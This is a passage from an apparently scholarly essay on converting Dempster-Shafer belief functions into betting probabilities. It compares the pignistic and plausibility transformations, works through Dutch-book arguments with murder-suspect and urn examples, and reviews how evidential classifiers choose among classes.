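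Fagin and Halpern propose a different rule, under which the updated belief in an event is its lowest conditional probability in the credal set. After Peter's alibi, Mary has belief 1/2 and plausibility 1, which corresponds to mass 1/2 on {Mary} and 1/2 on {Mary, Paul}. Dividing each mass equally among the members of its set gives Mary a probability of 3/4. So even an agent who always updates before converting has to choose an updating rule, and that choice affects the probabilities used for betting.

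*Probabilistic Belief Change* (Voorbraak, 1999) draws a distinction that helps explain the disagreement. An agent with a set of probability functions can condition each of them on the news, or can "constrain" the set by keeping only the functions that already gave the news probability 1. Voorbraak notes that conditioning can increase ignorance, while constraining never does. In the murder case, conditioning widens Mary's probability from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 1/2 to 1. Constraining leaves only the function with q = 1, under which Mary's probability is 1/2.

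Constraining would be appropriate if someone in the organisation revealed that the Godfather always used Paul when the coin landed tails, because that would be evidence about his method. An alibi concerns this one murder and leaves his method unknown. Smets's 1/2 is clearly right for the first kind of evidence, but for an ordinary alibi it also requires the premise that Peter's innocence has no bearing on how the coin landed.

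### The plausibility transformation

An agent who wants the same answer in either order can use the plausibility transformation. Voorbraak described it in 1989 as a Bayesian approximation of a belief function, which takes less computing to combine with other evidence. Cobb and Shenoy go further and argue that it is the correct translation of a belief function into a probability function. It divides each possibility's plausibility by the total:

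Pl_P(x) = Pl({x}) / Σ Pl({y}), over all possibilities y

To see why the order doesn't matter, take two mass functions, m₁ and m₂. Under Dempster's rule, a product m₁(A) × m₂(B) counts towards the plausibility of x when the intersection of A and B contains x, which happens exactly when A and B both contain it. Before rescaling, the combined plausibility of x is therefore

Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B), over all A and B that both contain x

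= [Σ m₁(A), over all A that contain x] × [Σ m₂(B), over all B that contain x]

= Pl₁({x}) × Pl₂({x})

Rescaling multiplies every possibility's plausibility by the same number, so it doesn't change the final probabilities. An agent who converts first and then multiplies the two probability functions, as Bayes's rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood, gets the same result. An alibi is the special case in which the second plausibility is 0 for the cleared suspect and 1 for everyone else.

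In the murder case, each suspect has plausibility 0.5, so each gets a probability of 1/3. After Peter's alibi, Paul and Mary get 1/2 each, whether the attorney converts to probabilities before or after learning of it.

For the investor, the plausibilities of the three states are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8. Denœux's stocks then have these expected utilities:

| Stock | Plausibility transformation (0.50, 0.28, 0.22) | Pignistic (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
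|---|---|---|
| f1 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| f2 | 44.4 | 43.8 |
| f3 | 28.9 | 21.8 |
| f4 | 37.7 | 33.4 |

Both conversions lead the investor to buy f2. If the investor then learns that state 3 will not occur, the plausibility transformation gives state 1 a probability of 0.64 whether the investor converts before or after updating. The pignistic probability of state 1 is 0.75 if the investor converts first and 0.72 if the investor updates first. The investor keeps f2 in every case, so the order matters little in practice here.

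### Thirty sensors

Small differences of this kind can accumulate. Cobb and Shenoy take an example from François Delmotte and Smets in which 30 sensors report whether a target is a friend or a foe. Eleven good sensors each work with probability 0.99, and nineteen weaker ones each work with probability 0.9. When a sensor is not working, nobody knows how its reading relates to the target. Ten good sensors and one weaker one report a friend, while one good sensor and eighteen weaker ones report a foe.

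Combining the reports by Dempster's rule makes a friend about ten times as plausible as a foe. Converting each report to pignistic probabilities and then multiplying makes a foe about eleven times as probable as a friend. The equal division has changed the relative weight of the two kinds of sensor:

| Odds in favour of what one sensor reports | Good sensor | Weaker sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 1 / 0.01 = 100 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |
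| Pignistic | 0.995 / 0.005 = 199 | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 |

Two weaker sensors exactly balance one good sensor when we use plausibilities, since 10 × 10 = 100, but outweigh it when we use pignistic probabilities, since 19 × 19 = 361.

Smets avoids the problem by combining all the reports before converting the result to probabilities. Cobb and Shenoy object that an agent cannot keep deciding separate from reasoning, because its decisions affect what it is later uncertain about. Smets's agent can still convert afresh for each decision, but the bets it makes before and after new evidence may be inconsistent, and a bookmaker could try to exploit this.

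The example is also weaker evidence against early conversion than it looks. A Bayesian who thought a broken sensor reports "friend" or "foe" at random would use the odds of 199 and 19 and conclude the target is probably a foe. To get the odds of 100 and 10, the Bayesian would have to assume that a broken sensor was certain to give the reading it gave. As with the Godfather, Dempster's rule has the same effect as an assumption about an unknown mechanism. If the sensors' makers know how broken sensors behave, that knowledge should decide between the two answers.

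### Should anyone bet with plausibilities?

The plausibility transformation gives Mary a probability of 1/3 before the alibi, although the attorney knows that the coin gave her a chance of 1/2. The mixture test exposed the same fault. Her probability is also lower than the belief in her guilt, 0.5. Cobb and Shenoy reply that a probability has to lie between belief and plausibility only on the credal-set reading, which they reject. They also argue that someone who bets with pignistic probabilities is exposed to losses too, if the Godfather always prefers Peter to Paul. But the two cases differ, because the attorney knows the coin's chances but not the Godfather's preferences.

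Smets gives an example in which the difficulty is more severe. There are 70 possibilities, h1 to h70, with a mass of 0.30 on {h1}, 0.01 on {h2} and 0.69 on the set of everything except h1. The pignistic probability is 0.30 for h1 and 0.02 for h2. The plausibilities are 0.30 for h1, 0.70 for h2 and 0.69 for each of the others, so probabilities proportional to them make h2 more than twice as probable as h1. The plausibilities add up to 47.92 because the 0.69 counts in full for each of 69 possibilities, and dividing by this total gives h1 a probability of only 0.006. An agent with a belief of 0.30 in h1 who used this probability would sell a €100 bet on h1 for about 63 cents.

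Cobb and Shenoy defend the ranking by imagining that the agent receives many independent pieces of evidence identical to this one. After Dempster's rule combines 500 of them, nearly all the mass is on h2. Multiplying the plausibility probabilities also favours h2, whereas multiplying the pignistic ones favours h1. This shows which possibility such evidence would favour if it kept arriving, but it doesn't explain why an agent with one piece of evidence should already bet as if the rest had come in.

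Denœux accepts that the plausibility transformation is suitable for approximating a belief-function model with a probabilistic one, but in 2019 he knew of no argument for using it to make decisions. There is a partial argument when the evidence is statistical. If the plausibility of each hypothesis is proportional to the probability it gave to the data, the transformation gives the same result as Bayes's theorem with a uniform prior. A Bayesian who held that prior would have the usual reasons to bet according to the resulting probabilities, though the prior would depend on how the hypotheses were listed.

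Giang and Shenoy (2003), in *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions*, develop a decision theory for a class of belief functions that can arise from statistical evidence. In this class, the possibilities fall into separate groups, every focal set lies within one group, and the focal sets within a group are nested. The agent uses ordinary expected utility across groups. Within a group, the agent's bets reveal an implicit prior, which can express aversion to ambiguity. If a group has two hypotheses, an implicit prior of 1/2 for each means the agent is neutral towards ambiguity, and it gives the same odds as the plausibility transformation.

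The murder case belongs to this class, with {Mary} as one group and {Peter, Paul} as the other. The theory therefore gives a bet on Mary a value of 1/2, the coin's chance, whereas the plausibility transformation gives 1/3. The theory supports betting with plausibilities within a group, for an agent who is neutral towards ambiguity, but not across groups.

### Other conversions

Other conversions preserve different features of a belief function. One makes each possibility's probability proportional to its belief. Cobb and Shenoy reject it because it ignores the mass on sets of more than one possibility and gives no answer when all the mass is on such sets. In the murder case, it would make Mary's guilt certain before anyone had an alibi. *The barycenters of the k-additive dominating belief functions & the pignistic k-additive belief functions* (Burger and Cuzzolin, 2010) studies a conversion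 that keeps some of the imprecision, so that a decision can name a small set instead of a single possibility. The user chooses a maximum set size, and the mass on any larger set is divided among its permitted subsets in proportion to their size. With a limit of two, a mass on three suspects gives 1/9 to each suspect and 2/9 to each pair, while a limit of one gives the pignistic probability. *The Generalized Pignistic Transformation* (Dezert, Smarandache and Daniel, 2004) extends the equal division to possibilities that can be true together, and its method is designed so that the results still obey the laws of probability. It divides each mass equally among the regions it covers in a Venn diagram. If a patient may have flu, a cold or both, and all the mass is on flu, half goes to "flu only" and half to "flu and a cold". The patient then has a probability of 1/2 of having a cold, although the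 evidence concerned only flu.

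## Can a pignistic bettor be led into a certain loss?

In the example of the Godfather's three assassins, Smets's agent gives Mary a probability of 1/2 after Peter's alibi, whereas Bayes's rule, applied to the earlier pignistic probabilities, gives 2/3. A bookmaker who trades with the agent before and after the news can turn this difference into a certain profit. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit if the agent places all its bets at one time. The certain loss is awkward for Smets, who wanted agents to bet with probabilities because this protects them from Dutch books.

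### Bets placed at one time

The basic theorem comes from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, and Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2015), in *Coherence in the aggregate*, present it as a game. An agent posts a price βᵢ for each of several bets, where bet i pays 1 if event i occurs. An opponent then chooses how many of each bet to buy. The number σᵢ can be negative, which means that the agent buys those bets at the same price instead of selling them. Once the facts come out, the agent's balance is

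Σ σᵢ × (βᵢ − Vᵢ), over all events i

where Vᵢ is 1 if event i occurred and 0 if it did not. De Finetti proved that the agent is safe from a loss in every possible case exactly when the prices agree with some probability function.

Probabilities protect the agent because every bet has an expected value of zero under the function that supplies the prices, and so does every collection of bets. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so none can exist. On a fixed betting frame the pignistic probabilities are a probability function, so Smets's agent is safe. But the plausibility transformation gives the same protection, and so does an arbitrary rule that assigns each mass to the alphabetically first suspect. The theorem therefore supports betting with some probability function but gives no reason to prefer the equal division.

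An agent who uses belief values as prices for both buying and selling can be led into a certain loss. In the first murder case, "Peter or John" has belief 0.8 and each man alone has belief 0. The agent would therefore pay €80 for a €100 bet on the pair and sell €100 bets on Peter and on John for nothing. If either man is guilty, the agent collects €100 and pays it out again. If Mary is guilty, none of the bets pays. The agent loses €80 in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet in such a collection is fair by the agent's own prices, and only the combination guarantees the loss.

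The pignistic agent needs a fixed betting frame to avoid a certain loss. The power-plant guard, who prices C1 at 1/2 and D1 at 1/3 although they always occur together, would pay €30 for a bet that returns €60 if C1 occurs, and would sell the same bet on D1 for €20. The payoffs cancel, so the guard loses €10 whatever happens. Smets can answer that an agent offered both bets faces one decision, which needs one betting frame, and that C1 and D1 have the same price on any one frame. The guard loses only by treating the bets as two decisions.

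### Buying before the news and selling after it

Now add a second round of bets. Suppose everyone knows that tomorrow the agent will learn whether Peter is the killer. Today's pignistic probabilities are 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 for each man. The bookmaker proposes three trades, each at the agent's own price:

- Today the agent pays €80 for a conditional bet, which pays €120 if Mary is guilty. If Peter is guilty, the bookmaker refunds the €80. The price is fair because Mary's probability, conditional on Peter's innocence, is 2/3.
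- Today the agent also pays €15 for a side bet that pays €20 if Peter is innocent, which has probability 3/4.
- Tomorrow, if Peter is innocent, the agent sells the bookmaker a €120 bet on Mary for €60, because her pignistic probability is then 1/2.

| Agent's gain or loss | Mary guilty | Paul guilty | Peter guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet on Mary | +€40 | −€80 | €0 |
| Side bet | +€5 | +€5 | −€15 |
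| Bet sold tomorrow | −€60 | +€60 | – |
| Total | −€15 | −€15 | −€15 |

If Peter is innocent, the agent sells the bet on Mary for €60 after buying it for €80. The side bet pays back the €20 difference but costs €15, so the agent loses €15 overall. If Peter is guilty, the agent still loses the €15 it paid for the side bet. If the bet on Mary is scaled to pay 1, its two prices are 2/3 and 1/2, the side bet pays 1/6 and costs 1/8, and the certain loss is 1/8.

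The loss equals the gap between today's price and the price the agent should expect tomorrow. By today's probabilities, the expected value of tomorrow's pignistic probability for Mary is

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.375

yet the agent prices her at 0.5 today. Under Bayes's rule the expected value would be 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, the same as today's.

A bookmaker can exploit the gap without any conditional bets. In *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, Shafer (2010) sets out an eighteenth-century argument by Abraham De Moivre about the price of a bet on two events. Following that argument, the bookmaker pays the agent €45 for a ticket that pays €60 if Peter is innocent. If he is, the bookmaker uses the €60 to buy a ticket that pays €120 if Mary is guilty. The bookmaker has therefore obtained a bet on Mary for €45 and can sell the agent the same bet today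 for €60, again making a profit of €15.

In the three prisoners problem, the bookmaker doesn't need a side bet to guarantee a profit. Dempster's rule raises A's probability of being spared from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the jailer gives. Before the jailer answers, an onlooker who bets at these probabilities would accept €40 for a bet that pays €120 if A is spared. Afterwards, the onlooker would buy it back for €60, losing €20 whatever happens to A.

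Someone who uses Bayes's rule carelessly can also be led into a certain loss. Suppose an insider will certainly clear exactly one innocent man. If a bettor just deletes that man and rescales, Mary's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 whichever man it is. The bettor will therefore sell a €120 bet on her for €60 before the announcement and buy it back for €80 afterwards, losing €20. Smets's agent stays at 1/2 and loses nothing. A careful Bayesian also avoids the loss, by conditioning on the insider's announcement instead of on the man's innocence.

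### What the bookmaker has to know

Today's prices agree with one probability function and tomorrow's agree with another, so neither set alone exposes the agent to a certain loss. In *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Colin Howson credits Ian Hacking with first pointing out that abandoning Bayes's rule therefore does not by itself make an agent vulnerable to a Dutch book. Defenders of the argument responded by considering an agent who adopts, in advance, a rule for updating on any answer that might arrive. Armendt describes how a bookmaker who knows the rule can find a conditional bet that the agent will price differently after the news, then buy it at the lower price and sell it at the higher one.

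Smets's agent has such a rule, because Dempster's rule fixes tomorrow's price. A bookmaker who didn't know the rule would not know whether to buy or sell today. For example, an agent who updated by Fagin and Halpern's rule and then divided the masses equally would price Mary at 3/4 tomorrow. The trades above would earn that agent €15 if Peter is innocent. To guarantee a profit against this agent, the bookmaker would have to reverse the two trades on Mary and keep the side bet.

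The argument also requires the agent to be certain of learning whether Peter is the killer. In reality, an alibi may not turn up even if Peter is innocent, and then the bookmaker has no occasion to make the third trade. Today's bets could instead depend on whether an alibi turns up, but that event isn't on the list of three suspects, so today's pignistic probabilities give no price for it. Bayesians face a related difficulty. Shafer notes that they accept conditioning only when the agent learns nothing else relevant, and that de Finetti himself thought people usually do learn something else.

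### The dispute between Smets and Snow

Smets answered the argument in a 1993 workshop paper. Its title says that nobody can build a Dutch book against the transferable belief model, even though the model does not update by Bayes's rule. The title therefore concedes that today's conditional price differs from tomorrow's price. If the news is certain to come, an agent who accepts all three trades is certain to lose, so Smets has to deny that the agent would accept them all. The summary in his list of publications says the paper solves the problem of dynamic decisions with belief functions, which suggests that he rejected the assumption that the agent prices each trade on its own.

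An agent who looks ahead can indeed see that the three trades together lose €15, and refuse to start. But looking ahead creates a different problem. Suppose the bookmaker makes only one offer, to buy a €120 bet on Mary tomorrow for €70 if Peter is innocent. By today's probabilities, a plan to accept is worth

0.75 × 70 − 0.5 × 120 = −€7.50

so the agent should plan to refuse. Tomorrow, with Mary at 1/2, the same sale is worth 70 − 60 = €10, and the agent will want to accept. An agent who keeps to the plan acts tomorrow as if Mary's probability were 2/3, which is the Bayesian answer. An agent who keeps Smets's 1/2 has to abandon the plan, although it knew today exactly what it might learn.

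Snow (1998) argued in *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books* that a pignistic bettor can be led into a certain loss. Zhou and Feng cite the paper for the claim that the model is vulnerable because it separates betting from believing. On their account, Snow rejects Smets's assumption that an agent can revise beliefs by one rule, recalculate betting odds each time, and still bet coherently. Smets does not seem to have published a reply. His publication list, last updated in March 2005, includes answers to other critics, such as Judea Pearl, but none to Snow.

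Zhou and Feng remove the conflict by changing how the agent updates its beliefs. When news rules out part of a focal set, their rule multiplies the set's mass by the prior probability of the surviving part divided by that of the whole set. With equal priors, learning that Peter is innocent leaves Paul with half of the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}, or 0.25. Rescaling then gives Mary 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. They prove that under this rule the agent gets the same probabilities whether it converts its beliefs before or after the news, which removes the difference the bookmaker needs. But the rule abandons Smets's principle that all of the mass on {Peter, Paul} should transfer to Paul.

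### Bets that may never be settled

De Finetti's game assumes that someone eventually finds out whether each event occurred. In another 1989 paper, Jaffray considered bets for which this may not happen. Petturiti and Vantaggi explain in *How to assess coherent beliefs* (2021) that he had in mind contracts whose clauses take effect while some of the facts are still unknown. Under his rule, a bet pays only if the facts known at that point imply that its event occurred.

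In the first murder case, the agent lost €80 by using beliefs as prices. Suppose that on the settlement date the police have established only that the killer was a man. The bet on "Peter or John" pays €100, but the separate bets on Peter and on John pay nothing, because nobody has proved either man guilty. The agent paid €80 and so gains €20, which means the loss is no longer certain.

Flaminio and colleagues report that Jaffray proved an agent betting under this rule avoids a certain loss exactly when the prices agree with some belief function. Suppose the mass on each set is the probability that the police will establish that the truth lies in that set and nothing more precise. The belief in an event is then the probability that a bet on it will pay. Every bet at that price therefore has an expected value of zero, which rules out a certain loss, as in de Finetti's game.

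Petturiti and Vantaggi show that a second test, which involves no bets, picks out the same prices. For each event, the agent pays a penalty equal to the square of the difference between its stated belief and the result, where the result is 1 if the established facts imply the event and 0 otherwise. The agent fails if some other set of beliefs would have a lower total penalty in every case. Someone with a belief of 0.6 in Peter's guilt and 0.6 in his innocence fails:

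| What the police establish | Penalty with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.6 | Penalty with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Peter is guilty, or Peter is innocent | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Beliefs of 0 and 0 pass because their penalty is 0 if the police establish nothing, and no other beliefs can have a lower penalty in that case. When all the facts always become known, both tests reduce to the ones de Finetti gave for probabilities.

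Jaffray's theorem shows that Smets's premise, that coherent bets require a probability function, holds only for bets that somebody will settle completely. It doesn't show that belief functions are good prices for ordinary bets. Under Jaffray's rule, a bet on Peter's guilt pays only if his guilt is proved, so a low price is reasonable because he may be guilty without anyone proving it. A bet that pays whenever he is guilty is worth more. The investor's stocks are like the second bet, since they pay according to the scenario that occurs, whether or not any economist can identify it. So Jaffray's theorem gives the investor no reason to replace the pignistic probability.

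Another approach keeps ordinary bets but lets the agent's buying and selling prices differ. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017), by Kerkvliet and Meester, treats a degree of belief as the highest price at which the agent will buy a bet, and proves a counterpart of the Dutch book theorem for belief functions. The paper does not use Dempster's rule. If an agent with one-sided prices did use it, the bookmaker could still profit in the Godfather case. Mary's belief and plausibility are both 0.5 today, and both are 0.5 tomorrow if Peter is innocent. The agent would therefore buy a €120 bet on her for €60 today and, if Peter is innocent, be willing to sell it for €60 tomorrow, breaking even. If Peter is guilty, the bet is worthless and the agent loses €60. The bookmaker can't make this loss certain, because the agent has no belief in Peter's guilt and so won't pay to insure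 against it.

### From losses to beliefs

A certain loss is evidence about an agent's prices. Since Smets denies that prices measure beliefs, the static argument leaves his belief functions untouched.

The dynamic argument is harder for Smets to dismiss, because it concerns only prices, and he relied on the threat of certain losses to show that prices should be probabilities. He could reply that only bets made at the same time need to be coherent with each other. Some Bayesians have also come to doubt the dynamic argument. *U-Phil* (2012), a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, quotes Howson's complaint that the argument condemns "the entirely rational claim that I may be induced to act irrationally". For example, someone who expects to be drunk and overconfident tomorrow has good reason not to match today's odds to tomorrow's. But Smets can't use this defence, because he regards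 both the price before the alibi and the price after it as rational.

The argument would have some force even if there were no bookmakers. An agent who will pay €60 for a bet on Mary, but values a sequence of trades that yields the same bet at €45, has put two prices on the same thing. That is a fault, but the argument doesn't show which price to change. The agent could move to 2/3 after the alibi, or revise today's equal division between Peter and Paul.

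Avoiding a certain loss also doesn't make an agent's opinions reasonable. A Bayesian who is convinced, without evidence, that the Godfather always prefers Peter to Paul will be certain of Mary's guilt after Peter's alibi. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit from this person, but one who knew that the Godfather prefers Paul could expect to make a lot of money.

Shafer proposes a different connection between belief and betting, which he names after the French mathematician Jean Ville. On this reading, an agent who states odds judges that no strategy for betting at them will multiply the money risked by a large factor. Shafer argues that this reading justifies both Bayesian conditioning and Dempster's rule, whereas the usual reading, on which the agent offers to bet at the odds, fits only probabilities.

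On this reading, someone who keeps Mary at 1/2 after the alibi is predicting that nobody could get rich by betting on her at even odds. Suppose an opponent stakes a third of their capital on Mary in each of 100 such murders in which Peter turns out to be innocent. If the Godfather tosses a second coin to choose between the men, Mary will be guilty about two-thirds of the time, and the opponent will typically multiply their money about 290 times. If he always picks Paul over Peter, she will be guilty about half the time, and the opponent will typically lose more than 99 per cent of their money.

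## What people and classifiers do

Smets defended the pignistic rule as a standard for rational betting, but people often bet differently. Some of their choices conflict with any rule that uses a single probability function, while others depend on how they divide the uncommitted mass. Classifiers provide another kind of test, because researchers can count how often a classifier's decisions are right.

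### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The evidence about a ball drawn at random puts mass 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, so each colour has a pignistic probability of 1/3. Daniel Ellsberg described two choices between bets that pay $100:

| Choice | Bet with a known chance | Bet with an unknown chance |
|---|---|---|
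| First | Red (1/3) | Black (0 to 2/3) |
| Second | Black or yellow (2/3) | Red or yellow (1/3 to 1) |

The pignistic rule is indifferent in both choices, but Ellsberg found, as Denœux and Shenoy recount, that people often prefer red in the first and "black or yellow" in the second. No probability function fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the reverse, because yellow wins with either bet in the second choice. This pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle and is evidence against Bayesian betting and the plausibility transformation as much as against the equal division. Jaffray's rule fits both preferences if the pessimism index is above 0.5.

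*Decision Making Under Ambiguity* describes a simpler experiment by Einhorn and Hogarth. Their subjects imagined one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. They could win $100 by drawing a ball of a specified colour, and most preferred the urn with known proportions. The pignistic probability of winning is 0.5 with either urn. Strat's rule is a special case of Jaffray's, so the paper goes too far in saying that only Strat's approach explains Ellsberg's result.

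### One red ball

All the conversions fail to predict Ellsberg's choices, so those choices can't show which conversion comes closest to human behaviour. Jiroušek and Shenoy (2017), in *Ambiguity Aversion and a Decision-Theoretic Framework Using Belief Functions*, put a more useful question to their audiences. An urn contains n balls, exactly one of which is red. The rest may be blue, green, orange, white or yellow, in any proportions. The player names a colour and wins $100 if a ball drawn at random has that colour.

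Jiroušek and Shenoy call these experiments ad hoc and give no sample size or exact figures. They say the respondents, usually students or researchers interested in AI, knew Savage's theory. With up to seven balls, everyone chose red. Most people stopped choosing red at eight or nine balls, but a few still chose it at ten and eleven.

The evidence puts mass 1/n on {red} and (n − 1)/n on the set of the other five colours. Dividing the second mass equally among the five gives each a probability of (n − 1)/(5n), which exceeds red's 1/n when there are more than six balls. An agent who instead divides that mass equally between winning and losing gives a bet on blue a probability of winning of (n − 1)/(2n), which exceeds 1/n when there are more than three balls.

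| Rule or group | Largest urn for which red is still a best choice |
|---|---|
| Plausibility transformation | 2 balls |
| Equal division between winning and losing | 3 balls |
| Equal division among colours | 6 balls |
| Most respondents | 7 or 8 balls |
| A few respondents | 10 or 11 balls |

Equal division among colours comes closest to what people chose, though they stayed with red somewhat longer than that rule implies. Jiroušek and Shenoy therefore prefer equal division to the plausibility transformation here, although Cobb and Shenoy had earlier argued for the latter. Jiroušek and Shenoy interpret a belief function as a credal set, which Cobb and Shenoy did not.

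To account for the remaining difference, Jiroušek and Shenoy reduce each pignistic probability according to how much of it comes from uncommitted mass. With a coefficient c between 0 and 1, the weight on a colour x is

(1 − c) × BetP(x) + c × Bel({x})

Red keeps its full weight of 1/n because its chance is known. The other colours have a belief of 0, so their weights shrink by the factor 1 − c. Someone who chooses red with seven balls and another colour with eight has a coefficient between about 0.17 and 0.29, and someone who still prefers red with eleven has one above 0.5. Under the model, if nobody knows anything about an urn with six possible colours, a person with a coefficient of 0.28 would pay at most $12 for a $100 bet on red, while a pignistic bettor would pay $16.67.

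In Ellsberg's second choice, adding the adjusted weights of single colours makes "red or yellow" better than "black or yellow", which is the opposite of what people prefer. Jiroušek and Shenoy get the observed preference by applying the formula to each pair of colours as a whole. They choose this version because it fits that preference, and they leave open how to pick the right version in other problems.

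They also mention a practical reason for choosing red. Whoever filled the urn may have tried to prevent people from winning. A player who suspects this has evidence that the mass function leaves out. Their choice of red could then be consistent with expected utility and would not show their attitude to unknown chances.

### A thousand numbered balls

People sometimes prefer an unknown chance of winning to a known one. Denœux and Shenoy report a problem from Becker and Brownson, who credited it to a conversation with Ellsberg. Each of two urns holds 1,000 balls numbered from 1 to 1,000. The first has one ball for each number, and the second may have any number of balls with each number. A player wins $100 by drawing a particular number, say 687, from the urn of their choice. Many respondents chose the second urn.

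The pignistic rule's prediction here depends almost entirely on the betting frame. Dividing the mass equally among the numbers gives 687 a probability of 0.001 in either urn, so the rule values the urns equally and allows either choice. People's choices conflict with it only if they would pay extra for the second urn. Dividing the mass equally between winning and losing instead gives the second urn a 0.5 probability of winning, which makes it worth $50, compared with 10 cents for the first.

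This result is a problem for Jiroušek and Shenoy's adjustment, which can only lower the value of an unknown chance. With any coefficient above 0, their formula favours the first urn. A pessimism index of 0.85 would fit Ellsberg's choices, a switch away from red at eight balls, and the choice of the second urn here. But it also implies that someone would pay $15 to draw from the second urn, 150 times the value of a draw from the first. Asking people to price each draw would test this better than asking them to choose between the urns.

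Besides ambiguity aversion, Baillon et al. (2012) describe a tendency to treat uncertainty too much as fifty-fifty and to distinguish too little between levels of likelihood. This makes a very unlikely win, as with number 687, seem more valuable and a likely win less valuable. An agent who always divides the mass between winning and losing is the extreme case. The respondents in the one-red-ball problem showed the tendency less strongly, since they kept choosing red well past three balls.

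### What people's choices can show about a norm

A standard for rational betting can be correct even if people regularly fail to follow it, just as common mistakes in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic. Baillon et al. attribute the fifty-fifty tendency to a lack of understanding of uncertainty. If they are right, the tendency gives Smets no reason to change his rule.

Ellsberg's pattern is harder to dismiss as a mistake. Jiroušek and Shenoy call ambiguity aversion normal without claiming it is rational, and their respondents knew the theory their choices might violate. Someone who understands the sure-thing principle and still prefers the known chances may have a reason to reject the principle, which is why Shafer thought Bayesians could not ignore such violations. The one-red-ball answers are weaker evidence because they come from informal questions and suspicion could explain some of them.

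The urn results also create a practical problem for Smets, who proposed to infer an agent's beliefs from bets on several lists of possibilities. His method works only for people who already bet as he recommends, at prices that come from a pignistic probability. Suppose someone would pay $33 for a $100 bet on red in Ellsberg's urn, but only $20 each for bets on black and yellow. These prices add up to $73 rather than $100, so they don't come from a pignistic probability, and the method can't recover a belief function from them.

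### How a classifier picks a class

A classifier that produces a mass function over classes still has to choose one. If a correct answer is worth 1 and every error is worth 0, the expected utility of choosing a class is the probability of that class, so the pignistic rule selects the class with the highest BetP.

Other rules may choose a different class than the pignistic probability does. Suppose an image classifier puts mass 0.45 on {cat}, 0.25 on {dog} and 0.3 on {dog, wolf, fox}. The pignistic probability is 0.45 for cat and 0.35 for dog, so the answer is "cat". The plausibility is 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog, so the plausibility transformation leads to "dog".

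Many classifiers put mass only on single classes and on the whole frame, and then this disagreement cannot arise. With n classes,

BetP(x) = m({x}) + m(whole frame) / n

The equal division adds the same amount to every class's probability, so the class with the highest BetP also has the highest belief and the highest plausibility, and choosing by any of the three measures gives the same class.

The size of the probability matters when some errors are worse than others. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), one source supports a claim with mass 0.8 and another opposes it with mass 0.3. Combining them with Dempster's rule gives the claim a belief of 0.74, a plausibility of 0.92 and a pignistic probability of 0.83. A system that should act only if the probability is above 0.8 would act if it used the pignistic probability, but not if it used the belief.

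### Three ways to use the same rules

In *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems*, Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata (2025) tested a classifier that learns rules such as "if the first measurement is small and the second is large, the class is A". Cases can match a rule to varying degrees. In their new scheme, each matching rule contributes a mass function with some mass on single classes and the rest on the whole frame. The system combines these mass functions with Dempster's rule and chooses the class with the highest BetP.

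They compared this with two older schemes that used the same learned rules. One takes a vote among the matching rules, and the other uses only the strongest rule. They did 30 runs on each of 30 datasets and scored the answers by macro F1, which measures how well a system finds the members of each class without wrongly including others, and counts every class equally.

After 50 passes through the training data, the new scheme scored an average of about 0.5 percentage points higher than voting and 2.3 points higher than the strongest rule. It was significantly better than voting on six datasets, significantly worse on two, and not significantly different on the other 22. The overall advantage over voting was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, although it had been after ten passes. Random Forest and XGBoost, two widely used methods that combine many decision trees,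 did better than the new scheme on many datasets.

None of this gain comes from the equal division. All the mass is on single classes and the whole frame, so choosing the largest single-class mass would name the same classes. The gain must come from how the scheme forms and combines the mass functions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Dempster's rule, because the new scheme also uses each rule's weights for all the classes, while in voting each rule supports only one class.

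High accuracy is little evidence that a classifier's probabilities are right, as one dataset on smokers shows. After 50 passes, the system scored about 95 per cent on new cases, although on average more than 0.99 of the mass was uncommitted. With two classes, the pignistic probability of the chosen class must then have averaged about 0.5, so anyone who used these probabilities to set odds would have offered roughly even odds on answers that were usually correct.

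### Naming more than one class

The size of the probabilities also matters if a classifier may name several classes. *Making Set-Valued Predictions in Evidential Classification* (Ma and Denœux, 2019) compared nine decision rules on the outputs of one neural network, so differences in the results came only from the rules. The network put mass on single classes and on the whole frame.

The credit for an answer that named several classes depended on a tolerance for imprecision. At a tolerance of 0.5, the answer earned the average credit of the classes named, which is the expected credit for choosing one of them at random. At a tolerance of 1, any set that contained the true class earned full credit. In one test, the right class earned 1 and a wrong class earned 0.1 or 0.2. At a tolerance of 0.8, naming the right class together with one that earned 0.2 gave a credit of 0.84.

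That test used a standard dataset of 625 cases with three classes. The table gives the average utility for three of the rules. The worst-case rule maximizes lower expected utility.

| Tolerance | Pignistic rule | Pignistic answers with one class | Worst-case rule | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9186 | 100% | 0.9186 | 0.9187 |
| 0.8 | 0.9028 | 69.6% | 0.9043 | 0.9191 |
| 0.9 | 0.9325 | 57.1% | 0.9339 | 0.9192 |
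| 1.0 | 1.0000 | 0% | 1.0000 | 0.9194 |

The pignistic and worst-case rules never differ by more than 0.002. Maximality behaves differently because it returns several classes only when it can't rank them, so the tolerance doesn't affect it.

At a tolerance of 0.8, the pignistic rule did worse than always naming one class, which scores about 0.919 at any tolerance. An agent with accurate probabilities would not expect to do worse by having the option to name several classes, so the network's pignistic probabilities were probably too cautious. The worst-case rule had the same problem, so replacing the equal division with a more pessimistic rule would not have solved it.

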